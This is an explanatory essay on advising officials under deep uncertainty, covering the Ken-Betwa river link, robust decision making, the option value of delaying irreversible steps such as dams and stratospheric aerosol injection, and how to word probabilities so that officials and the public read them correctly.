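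Bhopal Singh, who heads the agency responsible for river links, disputes the criticism and told Counterview (2024) that the project was based on detailed hydrological and simulation work. That may be true, and secrecy doesn't show that there is no surplus. Thakkar's evidence is also fairly weak. He points out that districts along the two rivers had similar rainfall from 2020 to 2023, but four years is a short record, and a surplus also depends on how much rain reaches the river and how much water people there use.

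A switching point would help here because the government could publish it without releasing secret data. Its engineers could state how much water the Ken must supply in a dry year for the canal to irrigate the promised 1.06 million hectares. Anyone could then check the reasoning behind that threshold, and reviewers with security clearance could compare the threshold with the measured flows. At the moment the public has only the word "surplus," with no figures for how large the surplus is or how often it occurs.

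A good set of futures would also include droughts that hit both rivers together. Business India's *Ken Betwa ILR project* cites studies that found the two basins flood and dry out at the same time. Suppose each river has a drought one year in five. If their droughts were independent, the Ken would have its usual water in 80% of the Betwa's droughts. If their droughts always coincided, the Ken would be short of water in all of them, and the Betwa would depend on water stored in the reservoir in earlier years. Varying the two rivers separately would therefore make the link look much more useful than varying them together.

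The government is more careful about drought than about the surplus. In a Q&A from its press office, the Press Information Bureau, it says it would not be appropriate to claim that the project will eliminate drought completely, and that the aim is to "substantially improve" water security. That is honest, but too vague for a stress test, which needs a level of water delivery that counts as failure.

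### When the project changes the rain

An analyst could vary the flows of both rivers over thousands of futures and still miss a way for river links to fail, because water models usually treat rainfall as an input that the project can't affect. But irrigated fields release moisture into the air, and some of it falls again as rain. *River interlinking can affect the Indian Monsoon* puts this recycled rain at up to 25% of India's summer monsoon rainfall, with the largest effect in August and September. Irrigation could also cool the land, weakening the temperature contrast with the sea that helps drive the monsoon.

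*River interlinking alters land-atmosphere feedback and changes the Indian summer monsoon* (Chauhan, Devanand and colleagues, 2023) combines a regional climate model with statistical methods for detecting cause and effect, and finds that river interlinking could reduce September rainfall by up to 12% in some regions already short of water. *Land-Atmosphere Interactions in Human-Natural Indian Summer Monsoon System* (Ghosh, 2024) concludes that neighboring basins, which planners traditionally treat as independent, affect each other through the atmosphere. If so, a basin's "surplus" could change once engineers start moving water.

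This is evidence about large-scale interlinking, and the effect of the Ken-Betwa link alone could be much smaller. The connections between basins may also shift as the climate and land use change, according to India Water Portal's *Interlinking rivers can influence the dynamics of the Indian summer monsoon*. The study was corrected in January 2024, so an advisor should check any figure against the correction before quoting it. A 12% loss is too uncertain to state as fact in a forecast, but it is a good reason to run every option twice, with and without the feedback. The result could still affect decisions about the other 29 links, which have not reached construction. If the government measures how much water the Ken-Betwa canal delivers, that record could serve as a signpost for those decisions.

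### Letting a language model write the planning model

Building a model for this kind of analysis takes a long time, partly because farmers and residents describe a problem in ordinary language and modelers need equations. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant draft one. It turned a description into a list of model parts, added the viewpoints of different groups, merged these into one model, and wrote the model as a Python program that planners can run over many possible futures. After each of these four steps, the researchers checked the result and asked for corrections.

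This approach was tested on two hypothetical problems, with four runs for each version of a problem. In one, a town earns money from activities that pollute a lake, and the damage becomes irreversible above a certain threshold. In the other, a wind-power producer bids in an electricity market. The language model merged the viewpoints without needing corrections, and it needed an average of 2.5 rounds to get the lake program right. The final lake programs closely matched a standard version that other researchers use.

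Its errors were in parts of the problem that matter for a dam. Its first draft handled the lake's threshold correctly in only one of the four runs. In the conversation that Pei and colleagues describe in detail, it treated the threshold as a fixed number, although the threshold depends on how fast the lake cleans itself. Its program later searched for the threshold within the wrong limits and got a wrong answer, and the formula for random pollution also contained a mistake. The program could run without crashing and still put the point of no return in the wrong place, which would spoil any search for the conditions under which a plan fails.

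When the researchers described the electricity market only briefly, the language model's first draft contained none of the eight deeply uncertain quantities they had in mind. This was partly because the description left them out, but residents will leave things out too. In one run, the model later proposed that some quantities assumed to be constant might drift over the long term. The researchers had it remove the idea because it did not match their reference version, though for a real dam it might have been the most useful part of the draft.

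The test was also easier than real planning because the researchers knew the right answer and could recognize an error, whereas a new dam has no reference version. No residents took part, and the researchers named the two viewpoints in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model can find groups that planners have overlooked. Newer models would probably make fewer programming errors, but someone who knows the river would still need to check what is missing. Pei and colleagues recommend the method only for a first draft that experts then verify.

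### Whether the probabilities come back unannounced

Critics of robust decision making can object that it hides the probabilities. Somebody has to choose the futures, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The range chosen also affects how often a project appears to fail. Suppose an analyst tests the full dam on benefits spread evenly between $1.6 billion and $4.0 billion. At a cost of $2.54 billion, the dam loses money in 39% of these futures. If the sponsor persuades the analyst to raise the lower limit to $2.2 billion, the share falls to 19%. If an opponent persuades the analyst to lower it to $1.0 billion, the share rises to 51%. An official who reads that the dam "fails in 19% of futures" will probably take this for a 19% chance of failure.

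Published analyses are open to the same criticism. In the Red River study, the researchers judged each operating rule by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations and assumed that no simulation was more likely than another. But the tenth-worst result depends on how many dry years they simulated. Helgeson also points out that experts set the limits for each input in scenario discovery, and that an input with wider limits is more likely to appear in the final boxes.

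Giving each future equal weight does not solve the problem either, because the probabilities then depend on how the analyst divides up the futures. With one wet and one dry future, the chance of a wet river is 50% and the staged dam ranks first. If the analyst splits the wet future into "wet" and "very wet" without learning anything new about the river, the chance of a wet river rises to 67% and the full dam ranks first.

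Choosing which futures to model still involves judgments about likelihood, but deciding whether a future is possible requires less agreement than deciding how likely it is. Hydrologists who cannot agree on the odds of a 30-year drought may still agree that one could happen. Modeling such a drought takes little more than computing time, and officials need it in the model to be able to weigh it, even if they later decide to give it less weight.

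An advisor can also report results that depend less on the selection. Moving the limits raised the share of failures from 19% to 51%, but the dam broke even at benefits of $2.54 billion in every case. The advisor should report the break-even figure and leave out the share of failures. The 57% switching point is slightly less secure because it depends on the one wet and one dry future chosen to represent all the others. The advisor can recalculate it with a harsher drought and show how much it changes.

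Under a rule based only on the largest regret, one far-fetched future can determine the recommendation. Good projects will be refused, and someone who keeps adding disasters can get every dam rejected. The advisor should therefore remove the extreme futures one at a time and tell officials if removing any single one changes the recommendation.

Helgeson also worries that scenario discovery maps the futures around one favored plan, which for a dam would usually be the sponsor's. The remedy is to repeat the search around each option in turn, which is easy for an AI advisor, though tedious for people.

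RAND describes a debate in which some experts argue that if analysts withhold probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. This is a serious problem for switching points, since an official who learns that the full dam needs a 57% chance still has to judge whether the chance is that high. But robust decision making allows probabilities, and analysts can test the options against several sets of them. If the hydrologists' estimates run from 25% to 50%, the advisor can tell officials that the staged dam has the highest expected value throughout that range. If the estimates run from 25% to 70%, the advisor should say that the hydrologists' disagreement affects the choice between the two dams, and give the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates.

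A set of futures can't include one that nobody has imagined. Zanutto and colleagues allowed for this in their contest, where the population may move outside the limits the teams receive at the start. A team that has kept some money and choices in reserve can revise its plan after 25 years. The owners of the staged dam could do the same, but the owners of the full dam would already have spent the money.

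## Identifying irreversible steps and valuing delay

A benefit-cost analysis of a dam can count the concrete, the flooded farms and the lost fish but leave out the cost of losing the chance to learn more before deciding. Once the owners have built the dam, nothing they learn about the river can change the decision. Losing that chance is a cost whenever what they learned might have led them not to build.

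Two economics papers from 1974 showed that builders who may learn more later should demand a larger expected gain from a step they cannot undo. This holds even for builders who don't mind risk and care only about the average outcome. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher, took up a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as if they were certain. Claude Henry, a French economist, reached a similar result in the other paper. The typical case was a dam on a wild river. An ordinary analysis could find that the dam would pay on average without considering that the river would be gone for centuries.

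Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and better information will become available. The OECD adds that both the money spent and the stream of benefits can be irreversible. A dam usually involves both, since its owners cannot recover the construction spending or restore the flooded gorge. The argument also applies to ordinary business because most investment spending is sunk and most can be delayed, as *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) points out.

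### What a five-year wait is worth

Suppose officials can build the full version of the invented dam now or wait five years, after which they will know whether the river is wet or dry. As before, the dam costs $2.54 billion, and it gains $1.46 billion if the river is wet or loses $0.94 billion if it is dry. Each future has a 50% chance, and the discount rate is 5% a year.

| Choice | Calculation, in billions | Value today |
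|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.5 × 1.46 − 0.5 × 0.94 | $0.26 billion |
| Wait five years, learn nothing, then build | 0.26 / 1.05⁵ | $0.20 billion |
| Wait five years, learn, build only if wet | 0.5 × 1.46 / 1.05⁵ | $0.57 billion |

The quasi-option value is the difference between the two kinds of waiting:

Quasi-option value = 0.57 − 0.20 = $0.37 billion

This is what the information is worth to owners who have already decided to hold off. Officials who are still deciding need to compare waiting with building now:

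Net gain from waiting = 0.57 − 0.26 = $0.31 billion

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized this broader measure in a 1994 book on investment. They treated the right to build like a financial option, which the owner gives up by using it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treated the two measures as the same idea. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* rejects that and splits the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a postponement value that does not depend on uncertainty. For the invented dam, the postponement value is −$0.06 billion, because the owners receive the same average gain five years later. It can also be positive, for example if dams were getting cheaper to build, even if the river's future were already known.

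Confusing the two can produce bad advice. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that quasi-option value measures the value of learning if the owners preserve the site for now. An advisor therefore cannot just subtract it from the dam's net value. Suppose the chance of a wet river is 70%. Building now is worth $0.74 billion and the quasi-option value is $0.22 billion, so the subtraction leaves a positive $0.52 billion and seems to favor building. But waiting is worth $0.80 billion, which is $0.06 billion more than building now.

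If the full dam is the only available design, building now is better than waiting only if the chance of a wet river is above about 75%. Since nobody can defend the sponsor's 50%, an advisor should report this threshold alongside the $0.31 billion figure.

### When waiting does not pay

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) says to invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the new information. In the example, deferral costs $0.06 billion and the information is worth $0.37 billion, so the owners should wait. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the question will be settled within five years.

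If the wait teaches the owners nothing, they simply lose the $0.06 billion. Most real studies fall somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing everything. If a study identifies the river's future correctly with probability a, and the owners follow its advice, waiting is worth, in billions:

0.5 × [1.46a − 0.94(1 − a)] / 1.05⁵

This exceeds the $0.26 billion from building now only if the study is right more than 67% of the time. For the river in the earlier signpost example, five years of readings would point to the right future about 69% of the time, just above that threshold, and waiting would gain about $0.02 billion instead of $0.31 billion. Ten years of readings would be more accurate, but the gain would fall to about $0.01 billion because the benefits would arrive later. Waiting more than 21 years would not be worthwhile, even for a study that was certain to be right.

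An advisor that recommends waiting should name a study that can give the owners information faster than a river gauge can. A tree-ring study might do this, because researchers can collect centuries of rings in a few seasons. Opponents who call for "more research" without saying which result would change the decision are asking for a delay with no quasi-option value.

Delay can also be expensive. Waiting would lose its advantage if construction costs rose by 31% more than general inflation over the five years. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If farmers pump more groundwater while they wait for the dam, the aquifer can compact and never again hold as much water. If that compaction would cost $2 billion in today's money and the dam would prevent it, waiting loses its advantage once the chance of compaction exceeds about 16%.

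For an all-or-nothing choice like the full dam, the prospect of learning more always strengthens the case for waiting. When builders can choose how much to build, that prospect may not favor a smaller first stage. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favors building less at first in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. An advisor should therefore check the numbers before telling officials that uncertainty favors a smaller first stage.

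### How hard a step is to undo

In most projects, some steps are much easier to undo than others. A dam's owners can abandon a survey at no further cost and resell land, perhaps at a loss, but they cannot reassemble a village after its residents have moved away or bring back a fish species that lived only in the flooded gorge.

*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* uses a single parameter for how reversible an investment is. For the invented dam, this could be the share of the cost that the owners would recover if they scrapped the dam after five years. Suppose the dam's benefits begin only after those five years. In a dry future, they would then be worth $2.04 billion, so the owners would scrap the dam only if they could recover more than 80% of its $2.54 billion cost. If they could recover only half, they would do better to keep it, and they would still lose the full $0.94 billion.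 A project that a sponsor calls "partly reversible" may therefore have the same possible loss as one that cannot be reversed.

A single share can't describe the loss of the village or the fish. An advisor should list such losses separately and state how long recovery would take, if it is possible.

### Putting particles in the stratosphere

Solar geoengineering is the hardest case, because the physical act is easy to reverse but the commitment may not be. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide or fine reflective particles high above the weather. Volcanic eruptions are evidence that this can work. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half, according to *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Erbach,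 2026).

The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review by Britain's national academy of sciences, estimates that 1°C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. That is roughly half to nine-tenths of what the Pinatubo eruption released, which was about 18 million tonnes. Erbach estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars a year and says the special high-altitude planes would take around a decade to develop.

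The particles fall out of the stratosphere within one to three years, so the aircraft have to keep flying. Meanwhile carbon dioxide stays in the air. If the flights stopped suddenly, the hidden warming would return much faster than it built up. The Royal Society expects at least half of it to reappear within the first decade:

Returning warming in the first decade ≥ 0.5 × masked warming

If the program were masking 1°C, at least 0.5°C would return in ten years. Erbach gives the current rate of warming as about 0.35°C per decade. If that warming also continued, the total would be at least 0.85°C in one decade, more than twice today's pace. This rapid warming, which critics call termination shock, would do the most harm to ecosystems that cannot move or adapt quickly.

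The danger grows with the amount of masking, so there is no single date on which the world becomes committed. The Royal Society estimates that a sudden stop would cause faster warming than in recent decades once masking exceeds about 0.4°C. It also says that a pause of a few months to a year would probably not cause a strong shock if the flights then resumed. Phasing out 1°C of masking evenly over 50 years would be gentler still, adding about 0.2°C of warming per decade, but somebody would have to keep the program running throughout.

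Nobody would know at the start how long the program had to last. Even with ambitious emissions cuts, Erbach expects the program to last around a century, until people have removed enough carbon dioxide to hold warming at 1.5°C. The people who start it would die long before it could safely end.

### What the models agree on

In climate models, a program coordinated across both hemispheres consistently lowers the average global temperature. The Royal Society considers the evidence for this robust, and also expects less sea-level rise, fewer wildfires and less extreme rain. Total rainfall falls more in the models than it would if emissions cuts produced the same cooling. The oceans would keep acidifying because the carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere.

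Models show that injecting particles only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could shift tropical rainfall substantially. A single country choosing injection sites for its own benefit could therefore do more damage than a coordinated program of the same size.

The models agree less as the questions become more local. They differ by a factor of two on how much sulfur dioxide each degree of cooling requires, and they disagree on the best latitudes for releasing it. They cannot reliably predict which regions would get too much or too little rain. Marine cloud brightening is an alternative method that sprays sea salt into low clouds or the air above the sea, and estimates of how much salt it needs differ by a factor of about seven.

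Relatively few models have simulated these programs, and they are closely related, so their agreement on the global average is weaker evidence than it looks. A farmer in a monsoon region also cares much more about local rain than about the global average.

### What a small trial can teach

A dam's owners can learn about the river while they delay building. But Erbach points out that much of what people want to know about aerosol injection may become clear only after somebody does it on a large scale, and that nobody could ever observe what the climate would have done without the program.

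Small solar geoengineering experiments can show how a material ages or how a plume spreads, but they cannot show what the material would do to the monsoon. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes proposed tests that would release about one kilogram of particles, far less than a plane flight emits. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes a British-funded balloon experiment that will release nothing. The balloon is due to carry mineral dust to an altitude of 15 to 22 kilometers, expose it for up to a few weeks and bring it back for analysis.

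Satellites could detect the added particle layer fairly easily, but detecting an effect on the climate would take a much larger intervention. The Royal Society cites a calculation that a three-month tropical experiment would need three times the effect of the Pinatubo eruption for instruments to reliably detect the change in the Earth's energy balance.

Temperature takes longer. Suppose the global average typically varies by 0.1°C from year to year around a known trend, and that each year is independent. To compare n years before the trial with n years after its start, a researcher needs about

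n = 2 × (1.96 × 0.1 / cooling)²

Detecting the effect of a trial that cools the planet by 0.1°C would take about 8 years of temperature data before the trial starts and another 8 after. A trial that cools it by 0.05°C would need about 31 years of data on each side, since halving the cooling quadruples the time needed. The real waits would be longer because the temperature trend is uncertain and warm years tend to come in runs.

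This suggests that a trial could be large enough to measure globally and small enough to stop. If a trial masked 0.1°C of warming, at least 0.05°C would return in the decade after it ended, well short of a shock. But the trial would need roughly a million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, which many governments would consider deployment rather than a trial.

Local effects are unlikely to have such a middle ground. The Royal Society reproduces four simulations of Beijing's temperature under the same program, which differ only in natural variability. Over the first ten years, the city appears to recover in one simulation, stabilize in another, and keep warming or start warming again in the other two. A Chinese official could therefore call the same program a success or a failure depending on luck. Rainfall is harder to judge than temperature.

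| Step | What happens if it stops | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed samples on a balloon | Nothing | How the material ages |
| Release of about 1 kilogram | The particles disperse and fall out | Plume behavior and some chemistry |
| About 1 million tonnes a year, masking 0.1°C | At least 0.05°C returns in a decade | Global cooling, after eight years or more |
| 8 to 16 million tonnes a year, masking 1°C | At least 0.5°C returns in a decade | Regional effects, perhaps after decades |

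An advisor can use a scale like this to keep officials from treating a balloon test and a planetary program as the same decision, and to identify where delay has quasi-option value. A government that postpones large-scale use to study particle chemistry will probably learn something, but it may wait a very long time for models to settle how regional rainfall would change.

### Who is moving ahead

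Public research funding is still small. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £56.8 million for 21 projects in May 2025, and Erbach reports that the whole field receives less than 0.1% of climate research funding.

Privately funded work is now faster and more ambitious than that British program, if not larger. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American startup, has raised $75 million, including $60 million announced in October 2025, and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). In May 2026 the company disclosed that its particles are made of amorphous silica, a common food additive. In a 2023 pitch to investors, it envisaged full-scale deployment as soon as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). Stardust has said that the pitch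 no longer reflects its thinking.

The new material makes forecasting harder because volcanoes provide a natural record for sulfate but not for silica. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, the physicist David Keith praises parts of the work but thinks the unknown risks of the new particles must be larger than those of sulfate. Ali Akherati, a scientist at the research nonprofit Reflective, notes that the company ran its chemistry tests at room temperature. In the stratosphere, sulfuric acid would condense on the particles and could give them the same surface as the sulfate they are meant to replace. An advisor that repeated the company's safety claims would be extrapolating from the laboratory to very different conditions.

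The rules are weak. In 2010, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to what amounts to a moratorium, with an exception for small controlled studies, and they reaffirmed it in 2024. But the text only invites governments to comply. The UN Environment Assembly could not agree in 2024 even to set up an expert group. In July 2025, all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for a non-use agreement, and in April 2026 EU governments called for a moratorium on deployment. Erbach counts four American states that have banned experiments. Alaska is instead moving toward permits with close oversight, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) describes approvingly.

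Political interest in solar geoengineering is growing faster than the rules for it. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) cites two former officials who said that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are privately considering the technology. *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a closed summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) warns that states and companies increasingly seek a strategic edge from the research.

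### Warming is irreversible too

Opponents of solar geoengineering have a good argument about irreversibility. A program that must run for a century binds people who had no say in starting it, and exposes them to rapid warming if a war or an economic collapse grounds the aircraft. In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that the technology is not a viable response to climate change. In a reply, *Precaution Means Non-Use*, campaigners for a non-use agreement welcomed that finding and argued that precaution requires governments to rule the technology out. More than 600 academics support such an agreement.

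Supporters of research answer that carbon dioxide emissions also bind future generations. SRM360 explains that ending emissions would stop further warming but not reverse it. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from a French research institute, cites a UN forecast that warming could peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. Erbach lists irreversible changes that become more likely above 1.5°C, including the melting of polar ice sheets, the loss of the Amazon rainforest and the collapse of a major Atlantic current. Temporary cooling might keep temperatures below such thresholds while people cut emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air.

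Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to both sides here, because each involves an irreversible step. A rule against irreversible steps therefore cannot settle the dispute, and Erbach notes that both camps invoke the precautionary principle. The answer depends on how large and likely each harm is, and on how much people could learn by waiting. Nobody can give defensible probabilities for most of these.

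The supporters' argument is stronger for research than for starting injections now. Cooling would begin within a couple of years of deployment, so a government that already had tested aircraft and particles could wait fairly late. A government without them would have to wait around ten years just for the planes. Postponing research could therefore remove the option of deploying in time, while postponing only deployment would preserve it. However, nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, so even a prepared government could wait too long.

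Opponents reply that research is harder to reverse than it looks. The French Academy of Sciences opposes research specifically on these methods because it could make the idea seem normal and discourage emissions cuts. Others fear that once companies have built the aircraft, someone will use them. Research programs can stop, however. Harvard abandoned its proposed stratospheric experiment in 2024 after years of controversy, and the Arctic Ice Project, which wanted to spread reflective glass beads on sea ice, also ended its research. But Stardust, unlike either of them, has investors who would be repaid only if governments bought its product.

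The evidence that research discourages emissions cuts is thin. Erbach cites an experiment with almost 2,300 people in which information about the technology changed neither their behavior nor their stated views on climate policy. But the experiment tested individuals, and the more serious worry is about governments and fuel companies.

Some proposals are meant to allow learning without a commitment to use the technology. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) argues that measurement tools must come before any decision and that engineered particles could help to build them. Better measurement would raise the value of waiting. But co-author Amyad Spector co-founded Stardust, which wants to sell both the particles and the monitoring. Public satellites would supply evidence from a source with less to gain, but the Royal Society warns of coming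 gaps in stratospheric measurements. Paying now to prevent those gaps would be useful whether or not anyone ever injects particles.

### What an advisor should flag

An AI advisor should first identify the step that makes a project hard to reverse, which for a dam is usually signing the construction contract, not getting the permit. With aerosol injection, the commitment grows as the aerosols mask more warming, so the advisor could ask officials to set a limit on masked warming, well below 0.4°C, that the program may not exceed without a new decision.

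The advisor should then state how much money and time undoing that step would take, and list separately any losses that no payment can reverse. It should also say who would bear these burdens. For a dam, a single net figure would hide the difference between the money the sponsor loses when officials delay it and the homes people in the valley lose if officials approve it too soon. The burden of stopping aerosol injection would fall mainly on later generations and on regions that cannot adapt quickly, many of which had little influence over the decision to start.

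An advisor that recommends waiting should name the study, its completion date, its chance of being right and the result that would change the decision. If no result would change the decision, the advisor should tell officials that they would gain nothing from learning by waiting. It should be equally blunt with a sponsor who claims that there is no time to learn. For the hypothetical dam, even a study that is right 80% of the time would make a five-year wait worth about $0.12 billion more than building now.

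Finally, the advisor should state what permanent losses delay could cause. For the hypothetical dam, the advisor should tell officials that waiting five years could gain $0.31 billion if it resolves the uncertainty about the river's future, but that a 16% chance of losing the aquifer would cancel that gain.

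## Wording uncertainty so that officials and the public read it correctly

An official who reads that the river will "likely" stay wet may take that to mean 60% when the advisor meant 90%. For the hypothetical dam, this misreading could change the decision. At 90%, the full dam is the best choice, but at 60%, the best choice depends on how large a cost overrun the advisor assumes.

### The climate panel's two scales

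Since about 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has tried to give such words fixed meanings. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask the panel's authors to separate how probable an outcome is from how good the evidence for a finding is.

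The likelihood scale has seven terms for how probable an outcome is. "Virtually certain" means a probability of 99% to 100%, "very likely" 90% to 100%, "likely" 66% to 100%, "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%, "unlikely" 0% to 33%, "very unlikely" 0% to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" 0% to 1%.

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high." Authors choose a level by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence is separate from probability. Someone can assign a 50% probability with very high confidence, as with a fair coin landing heads, or with almost no evidence, as a sponsor might when estimating whether a river will dry up.

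Under the guidance, authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say so and give neither a probability nor a confidence level. The sponsor's 50% would fail this test. An estimate of the dam's cost would probably pass, because many finished dams have records and most studies agree that dams tend to overrun.

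The IPCC did not always separate confidence from probability. Its guidance for the 2001 assessment defined "medium confidence" as a probability of 33% to 67%, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). The panel's sixth assessment kept the 2010 system, but critics quoted in *Confident, likely, or both?* say that IPCC authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Officials who see "likely (medium confidence)" once a year will hardly understand the scales better than those authors. An AI advisor can keep the distinction without the labels, for example by writing that two studies of the river disagree and that both rely on short records.

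### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table translating the terms into probabilities at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, with one group shown the official range and the other a narrower one.

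| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely," and a quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers in the text cut the share of estimates that fell outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The translation table helped much less. Only 6% of people who could open it gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly within the IPCC's, compared with 3% of those who could not.

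The result held beyond the American university community that all the participants came from. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) drew on almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), Budescu told the panel that readers in all 25 samples placed the terms closer to 50% than intended. Putting numbers beside the words helped across samples and made interpretations more similar across languages, which would be useful for a project on a river that crosses a border.

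Because of this misreading, officials may refuse a safe dam when an advisor calls a spillway failure "very unlikely" and they take that to mean a one-in-three chance. They may also build a bad dam if they take a "very likely" ruinous drought to have only a 65% chance.

N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft an IPCC summary, saw no reason to change its wording. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms at the report's launch and that none had seriously objected. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misread a word don't usually know it, a problem Budescu and colleagues call an illusion of communication. Policymakers at a launch may well understand the terms better than the public does, but someone would have to test that.

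A numerical range avoids false precision, as words do. *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organizations prefer words because an exact number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety authority (EFSA), finds that research consistently criticizes probability words used alone.

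Redefining the words would also help. Budescu reports that cutoffs taken from people's everyday usage matched about 40% of readings in Australia and Britain, compared with 26% for the IPCC's cutoffs. But even a word everyone understood could be too coarse for the decision. The full dam needs a 57% chance of a wet river at the median cost overrun and 82% at the mean. "About as likely as not" includes chances above and below 57%, and "likely" includes chances above and below 82%, so an advisor that used only these words would leave out what officials need to know.

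### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Sponsors and scientists sometimes keep ranges out of summaries because they fear the public will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first experiment, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

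The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations:

d = (average rating with doubt − average rating without) / typical spread of ratings

An effect of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. The table combines the four experiments.

| How the text expressed doubt | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
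| Verbal statement | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range barely affected trust in the number and did not affect trust in the people behind it. The verbal statement reduced both more. Single words such as "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect on trust or on how uncertain the number seemed. The pattern also held for migration figures, and people's prior views on migration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. In a fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate again did not reduce trust.

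These figures describe the present, but a dam's expected benefits are forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of number in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first found a similar pattern for a current COVID-19 statistic among 10,519 people in 12 countries, then showed 2,309 people in Britain either a current or a predicted number of daily deaths. Giving a range did not significantly lower trust in either, while stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the numbers but not in their source.

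Giving a range may reduce trust so little partly because readers hardly notice it. People who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range from 371 to 1,081 rated it no more uncertain than people who saw only the 591. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling or halving the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Participants probably had no way to tell whether a range was wide. An advisor therefore has to explain what the range means for the decision, for instance that the dam makes money at one end and loses it at the other.

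Keeping trust high is also the wrong goal if the number is poor. Officials ought to trust the sponsor's $0.8 billion figure less once they learn what it depends on. "Some uncertainty" is a poor warning because it lowers trust by about the same amount whether the figure is slightly wrong or worthless.

An advisor also should not expect that stating doubt will raise trust. Kerr and colleagues never found that it did, though older studies had more mixed results. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. Almost all of these participants were members of the public judging human experts, so the results may not fully apply to officials who use an AI advisor.

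### How people respond to doubt from an AI system

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured two gaps between language models and their users. The calibration gap is the difference between how well a model's internal confidence matches its accuracy and how well users' confidence in its answers matches that accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's and users' ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

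In one study, 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which developers have long since replaced. The models answered the chosen questions correctly only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants overestimated their accuracy. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

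The researchers then varied the explanations, using three levels of expressed doubt and three lengths. When the doubt expressed at the start of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. The accuracy figures are now out of date, but people probably still tend to trust longer text more. An advisor that attaches a fluent 40-page appraisal to a weak river forecast may make the forecast more convincing without improving it.

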